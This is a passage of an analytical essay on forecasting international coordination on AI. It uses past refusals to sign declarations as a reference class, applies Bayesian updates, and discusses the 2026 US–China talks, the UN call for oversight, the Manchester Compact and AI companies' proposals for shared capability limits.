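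Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. They also preferred international rules to national ones, but by only about 3 points. In the two leading AI powers, Americans had no clear preference between international and national rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

An American president who refuses to sign an AI declaration in order to keep control at home therefore probably loses little support by doing so. Arguing that safety rules would hold back innovation, much as Vance did in Paris, is riskier because Americans were among the respondents who most favoured safety. A refusal could be more unpopular in Britain, where people preferred both safety and international rules. Yet Britain's refusal in 2025 drew only brief criticism, perhaps because ministers presented it as a demand for more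 attention to security.

Refusing to sign a military declaration may give a state's opponents even less to use against it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which draws on a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, found that the public was not categorically opposed to military uses of AI. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of such uses. However, Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for international rules was strongest for AI in war, so people can accept military uses of AI and still want governments to agree on limits.

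### From a survey to a real refusal

These surveys differ from real politics most in how much attention people pay. Every respondent reads the scenario, and Tingley and Tomz based their main results on people who had answered at least 80% of the comprehension questions correctly. They acknowledge that they measured how citizens would react if they learned of foreign criticism, which many never would. Suppose that 5% of voters hear that their government refused a declaration, and that approval among them falls by 22 points, as it did for the president who backed out of a war. Overall approval would fall by 1.1 points, too little for an ordinary opinion poll to detect. The real drop would probably be smaller, because a refusal breaks no promise and voters judge a leader on many other things. A long campaign, like the one over the Safe Schools Declaration, can make more voters aware of a refusal,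 but few declarations attract one.

The experiments on broken commitments also come mostly from the United States, whose voters may react differently from those of a small country that depends on the host. Levy and colleagues' sample was also unrepresentative of Americans, since 86% of respondents were under 44, compared with 44% of the country's adults. In an autocracy, public disapproval may matter much less to the government, so even a perfect survey would poorly measure how much refusing harms it.

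Foreign officials are a more important audience than voters for most declarations, but there is little evidence about them. UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective to Get Countries to Act* describes a survey of people closely involved in climate policy. Of those surveyed, 77% supported using the Paris Agreement's reporting system to compare countries' efforts, and 57% expected such comparisons to affect their own country's performance substantially. These opinions concern pressure on states that have already joined, so they don't show what officials infer when another government refuses to sign.

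Researchers could test this directly by adapting the same design. They could describe to diplomats a state that signed a declaration, one that refused without explanation, or one that refused and asked for stricter rules, and ask how likely that state is to restrain its own use of the technology. A version in which the state had already passed strict rules at home would show whether diplomats give more weight to its conduct than to its signature.

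## How far refusals help to forecast coordination on AI

Until someone runs such a survey of diplomats, a forecaster's best starting point is what states did after refusing to sign earlier declarations. This history can serve as a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases used to estimate a probability.

### A table of past refusals

The table below covers states that could have joined a non-binding text, publicly stayed out, and left enough evidence of what they did next. Each case gets one of three scores, depending on whether, after five years, the state had joined the text or its successor, had adopted the substance without joining, or had done neither.

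The table excludes every AI declaration because texts that opened after early December 2021 are too recent to score. It also leaves out binding treaties and UN votes. The drone declaration is omitted because it is unclear which exporters the United States invited to join.

| State | Text | Outcome after five years | New ruling party in that time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Hague Code on missiles, 2002 | Neither | Yes |
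| China | Hague Code on missiles, 2002 | Neither | No |
| Bolivia | Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Neither | No |
| Ecuador | Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Joined (disputed) | No |
| Britain | Safe Schools Declaration, 2015 | Joined | No |
| United States | Paris Call on cyberspace, 2018 | Joined | Yes |
| United States | Christchurch Call, 2019 | Joined | Yes |
| India | Osaka declaration, 2019 | Neither | No |
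| Indonesia | Osaka declaration, 2019 | Substance only | No |
| South Africa | Osaka declaration, 2019 | Neither | No |
| Australia | Global Methane Pledge, 2021 | Joined | Yes |
| China | Global Methane Pledge, 2021 | Substance only (disputed) | No |
| India | Global Methane Pledge, 2021 | Neither | No |
| Russia | Global Methane Pledge, 2021 | Neither | No |

Five of the 14 refusers joined (36%), two adopted the substance without joining (14%) and seven did neither (50%). India's endorsement of the Hague Code doesn't count, because it came after 13 years.

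With so few cases, these shares are very uncertain. The Wilson interval suits small samples better than the usual textbook formula. For *k* cases out of *n*, the 95% interval is

(*k* + *z*²/2 ± *z*√(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4)) ÷ (*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96

For five cases out of 14, this gives (6.92 ± 4.00) ÷ 17.84, or 16% to 61%. Seven of the 14 converged in either way, and the interval for that share is 27% to 73%.

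Two of the scores are open to dispute. Ecuador never endorsed the Copenhagen Accord but let the Cancún conference adopt much of the Accord's content by consensus. China wrote its own methane plan, which has no target for total emissions. If China's plan doesn't count as adopting the substance, the share that converged in either way falls from 50% to 43%. The next table shows how other choices change the share that joined.

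| Change to the table | Share that joined | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 14 (36%) | 16–61% |
| Score Ecuador as "neither" | 4 of 14 (29%) | 12–55% |
| Add six refusers with little evidence on later conduct | 5 of 20 (25%) | 11–47% |
| Count each state once | 4 of 10 (40%) | 17–69% |
| Add the four votes against the declaration on Indigenous peoples | 9 of 18 (50%) | 29–71% |

The six added cases are Pakistan, Israel and Iran, which refused the Hague Code, and Iran, Algeria and South Africa, which refused the methane pledge. None of them joined within five years. The main table omits them because hardly anyone has written about their decisions. Its most serious bias is towards well-known refusals. Refusals become well known when the refuser is powerful or later joins, so the table probably overstates how often refusers join.

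The cases are also not independent. India, China and the United States account for half of them, and the two American endorsements, made six months apart under the same new president, are closer to one event than to two. The intervals therefore understate the uncertainty.

A third bias arises because hosts weaken texts to win signers, and the coding rule counts a refuser as having joined if it endorses a weaker successor. This bias will get worse as AI cases become old enough to score. The United States and Britain refused the Paris AI statement and endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later, so both will eventually count as joiners, although American policy had not changed. It would be wrong to add them now, because states that join quickly can be scored at once, while those still outside have years left to join. Early scoring would therefore count mostly joiners.

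### What went with joining

A new ruling party is the condition most closely associated with joining. Of the four refusers that got a new ruling party, three joined, compared with two of the other ten. If changes of party had nothing to do with joining, a split at least this lopsided would still occur about 9% of the time, and two of the three cases are the linked American ones. It is still plausible that a change of party makes joining easier, because a new government can reverse its predecessor's refusal without admitting a mistake. But it isn't necessary, since Canada reversed its vote on the Indigenous peoples declaration under the same prime minister.

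There is much less evidence that states that first refuse join later because compliance has become easier, as Russia's record on methane shows. Joining had required little from the start of the states that did join. Neither the American endorsement of the Paris Call on cyberspace nor Australia's endorsement of the methane pledge changed policy much.

India probably subscribed to the Hague Code because it wanted to join the Missile Technology Control Regime, but it did so only when admission was close. China wanted to join the same group and never subscribed to the code. The threat of losing money did not make Bolivia or Ecuador endorse the Copenhagen Accord.

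States that refused a text rarely needed it revised before they joined. Britain, Australia and the United States all joined unchanged texts that they had earlier refused. Ecuador is the only possible exception among the older cases, since the Cancún decision came out of more open negotiations. The New Delhi case suggests that a much weaker text can win over a refuser quickly.

Lasting refusals mostly came from governments that stayed in power and were protecting a policy they cared about. India has had the same prime minister since 2014 and has kept its freedom to regulate data throughout that time. Its objection to methane targets concerns the livelihoods of millions of farmers. Changing a declaration's host or wording would not remove either reason for refusing.

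### Applying the record to the United States and China

The November 2026 Paris Call on AI is a useful case for forecasting because the United States very probably could have joined and the text includes a request for outside evaluation of models. The next American president takes office in January 2029. Suppose the other party has a 50% chance of winning, and that the United States would join the Call, or an equally demanding successor, by November 2031 with probability 0.6 if that party wins and 0.1 if the present party does. The chance that the United States joins within five years is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 35%.

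The 0.6 is lower than the table's three in four because the sample is tiny and because evaluation would affect the country's most valuable companies, whereas the texts that earlier American governments joined late affected almost none of their policies. Most of the 35% probability falls after January 2029, so a forecast for 2027 or 2028 should be closer to 5%.

China has no comparable date to wait for. It has not since joined either of the texts in the table that it refused, and on military AI it has accepted general principles while avoiding detailed lists that others drafted. There is perhaps a 10% chance that it endorses the Paris Call by 2031. It is much more likely to adopt similar tests under its own rules, as it did with methane from coal mines, and a count of signatories would not show that.

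### Signatures and verified coordination

Most people who ask whether states will coordinate on AI care more about conduct than signatures. It is therefore more useful to forecast *verified coordination*, meaning that by the end of 2028 the United States and China both observe some limit or testing requirement on their most advanced models and each has a way to check the other's compliance. A starting estimate of 10% seems reasonable, because the two governments are talking and worry about some of the same dangers, but neither has given the other's evaluators access to its models. This estimate is a judgement, and readers who prefer 5% or 20% can apply the same adjustments to their own number.

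By Bayes' rule, the odds of verified coordination after a new observation are the earlier odds multiplied by how much likelier that observation is if coordination is coming than if it isn't. The current American administration refuses most texts that call for outside scrutiny, so another refusal would be unsurprising. Suppose the probability that it refuses the next such text is 0.75 if verified coordination isn't coming and 0.60 if it is, perhaps because it prefers to deal with China directly. The ratio is 0.60/0.75, or 0.8, so a refusal lowers the forecast from 10% to about 8%.

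An endorsement of the same text would be more informative than a refusal. Its likelihood ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.25, or 1.6, which would raise the forecast to 15%. But if the text were as undemanding as New Delhi's, the administration might endorse it with probability 0.95 in one case and 0.90 in the other, and the forecast would rise by only half a percentage point.

### Do declarations prepare the ground?

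One argument for giving declarations more weight is that they prepare later agreements even when they change nothing at first. Declarations preceded nearly all recent global human rights conventions. Negotiators also reuse their language. For example, China did not endorse the Seoul Blueprint on military AI, but it soon affirmed a narrower version of the Blueprint's nuclear clause with the United States. Some summits also create lasting institutions, such as the network of government bodies that test AI models, which the November Paris Call relies on.

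Sceptics can argue that this history overrepresents the successes. The 2005 cloning declaration led to no treaty, and the 2016 drone declaration never produced the detailed standards that its sponsor intended. Governments issue so many declarations that a treaty usually has one before it, even though most declarations don't lead to a treaty. The nuclear statement is also ambiguous evidence, since the two presidents might have made it even without the Blueprint.

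The sceptics are right about most summit texts. The two sides disagree about whether a summit produces anything lasting. A shared testing method or a staffed office makes a later agreement easier to reach, and officials keep working on it after the ministers leave. When a page of principles has no such follow-up, signing or refusing it is poor evidence of whether a state will coordinate later.

### Direct talks between the United States and China

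In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China warn each other of serious AI incidents. Negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Within a week, both governments announced the warning channel after a summit in Washington, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

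The channel is a plausible first step because each side benefits from it whatever the other does about regulation. But its design is still vague. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. Nearly two months later, public statements still did not include who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

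*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. That would go further than the warning channel, because comparing tests is a step towards checking each other's claims.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation of AI, while Xi called for coordination to keep the technology under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent said the two had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI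 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

As Bessent describes it, the Shenzhen agreement is much broader than the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons. It is also a reason not to read too much into refusals. Nine months earlier, the United States and China had both stayed out of the A Coruña text on military AI, and a forecaster who took that as opposition to human control would have been surprised by the agreement. It is unclear whether the agreement will affect any weapon. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how it will work. A promise about who takes a military decision is also very hard for a rival to check.

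The talks have so far continued despite the wider rivalry. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, but the presidents still discussed AI. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal to strain relations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint text on the warning channel there would be more informative than another statement about human control.

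### The UN call and the Manchester Compact

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked member states at an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November to produce within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). In September he had argued that isolated pauses which nobody can verify would not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

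A year is very little time to negotiate an international agreement. The UN General Assembly took four years to adopt even a non-binding declaration on human cloning. It could adopt a general resolution on AI by November 2027, but the chance of a framework with real oversight by then is perhaps 5%.

An American vote against it should hardly change the forecast, because Trump has repeatedly rejected global control of AI. A Chinese vote against it would be more informative. China has long favoured the UN as the forum for AI governance, so opposition would suggest that it objects to oversight rather than to Western-led forums.

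Britain is attempting something similar in a smaller group. It wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- humans can tell when AI is going wrong and can intervene;
- developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
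- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Only the second and third aims could support verified coordination, because outsiders can see whether a report or an inspection has taken place. The United States is also most likely to resist these aims. G20 leaders adopt their declarations by consensus, so a reluctant member can insist on weaker wording and then sign, instead of refusing. The United States and China might therefore both endorse a compact that no longer provides for independent checks, and this would look like a breakthrough. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs both countries to take part, but their participation matters only if the compact keeps those checks.

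Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new standards before the Miami summit. This may be difficult because the institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Inspectors can check whether a company ran a test, but they can't yet tell whether passing it means that a much more powerful system is safe.

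Britain's own laws will also be evidence of how serious it is about AI rules, and a bill requiring independent evaluation would be more persuasive than another speech. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI bill. That order is defensible because a country that legislates alone may drive companies elsewhere, but it also lets Britain lead a campaign for rules before accepting any itself.

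### Limits proposed by AI companies

AI companies may be able to coordinate before governments do. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each developer adopt "common limits" and not cross the next one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders then called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. These limits could loosen as safety methods improved, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

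In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic, a rival developer, by publishing the company's loss figures and offering to collaborate. He also objected that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A limit based on loss alone would therefore be easy to verify, but a company could stay under it while making its models much more capable.

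Outside access is a more promising sign. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In an earlier assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore had to trust METR, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic.

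A company that refuses to join an AI slowdown can undermine it more than a state can undermine a summit statement by refusing to sign, because the companies that slow down fall behind the one that doesn't. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). An agreement among American companies would also leave out Chinese developers. It would do little directly for verified coordination between the United States and China, but it could make a limit easier for governments to adopt by showing that it is workable.

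### How far each result should move the forecast

The estimates below all start from a 10% chance of verified coordination by the end of 2028. Each ratio is a judgement about how much more likely the observation is if such coordination is coming than if it is not.

| Test | Observation | Ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China talks | Leaders repeat that humans should stay in control | 1.1 | 11% |
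| | Both governments publish what triggers an alert and who handles it | 2 | 18% |
| | Each side's experts test the same models and exchange results | 5 | 36% |
| | Either side suspends the dialogue for six months | 0.5 | 5% |
| UN call | The Assembly adopts a general resolution without oversight | 1.1 | 11% |
| | The United States votes against a framework with oversight | 0.9 | 9% |
| | China votes against a framework with oversight | 0.7 | 7% |
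| Manchester Compact | The G20 agrees principles without independent checks | 1.1 | 11% |
| | The United States and China both accept independent checks | 3 | 25% |
| | Britain gets no compact, or one without the United States | 0.8 | 8% |
| Company limits | The main American developers adopt one limit and let outsiders check it | 1.5 | 14% |
| | A leading Chinese developer joins them | 3 | 25% |
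| | A company crosses a limit that it had publicly accepted, without showing safeguards | 0.6 | 6% |

The results overlap, so a forecaster should not multiply all the ratios together. Suppose Washington and Beijing publish their rules for alerts, and later both accept independent checks in the Manchester Compact. Multiplying the ratios for these two results, 2 and 3, would raise the forecast to 40%. But governments that had already agreed on alerts would be more likely to accept the compact anyway, so the second ratio might be only 2, which would put the forecast at about 31%.
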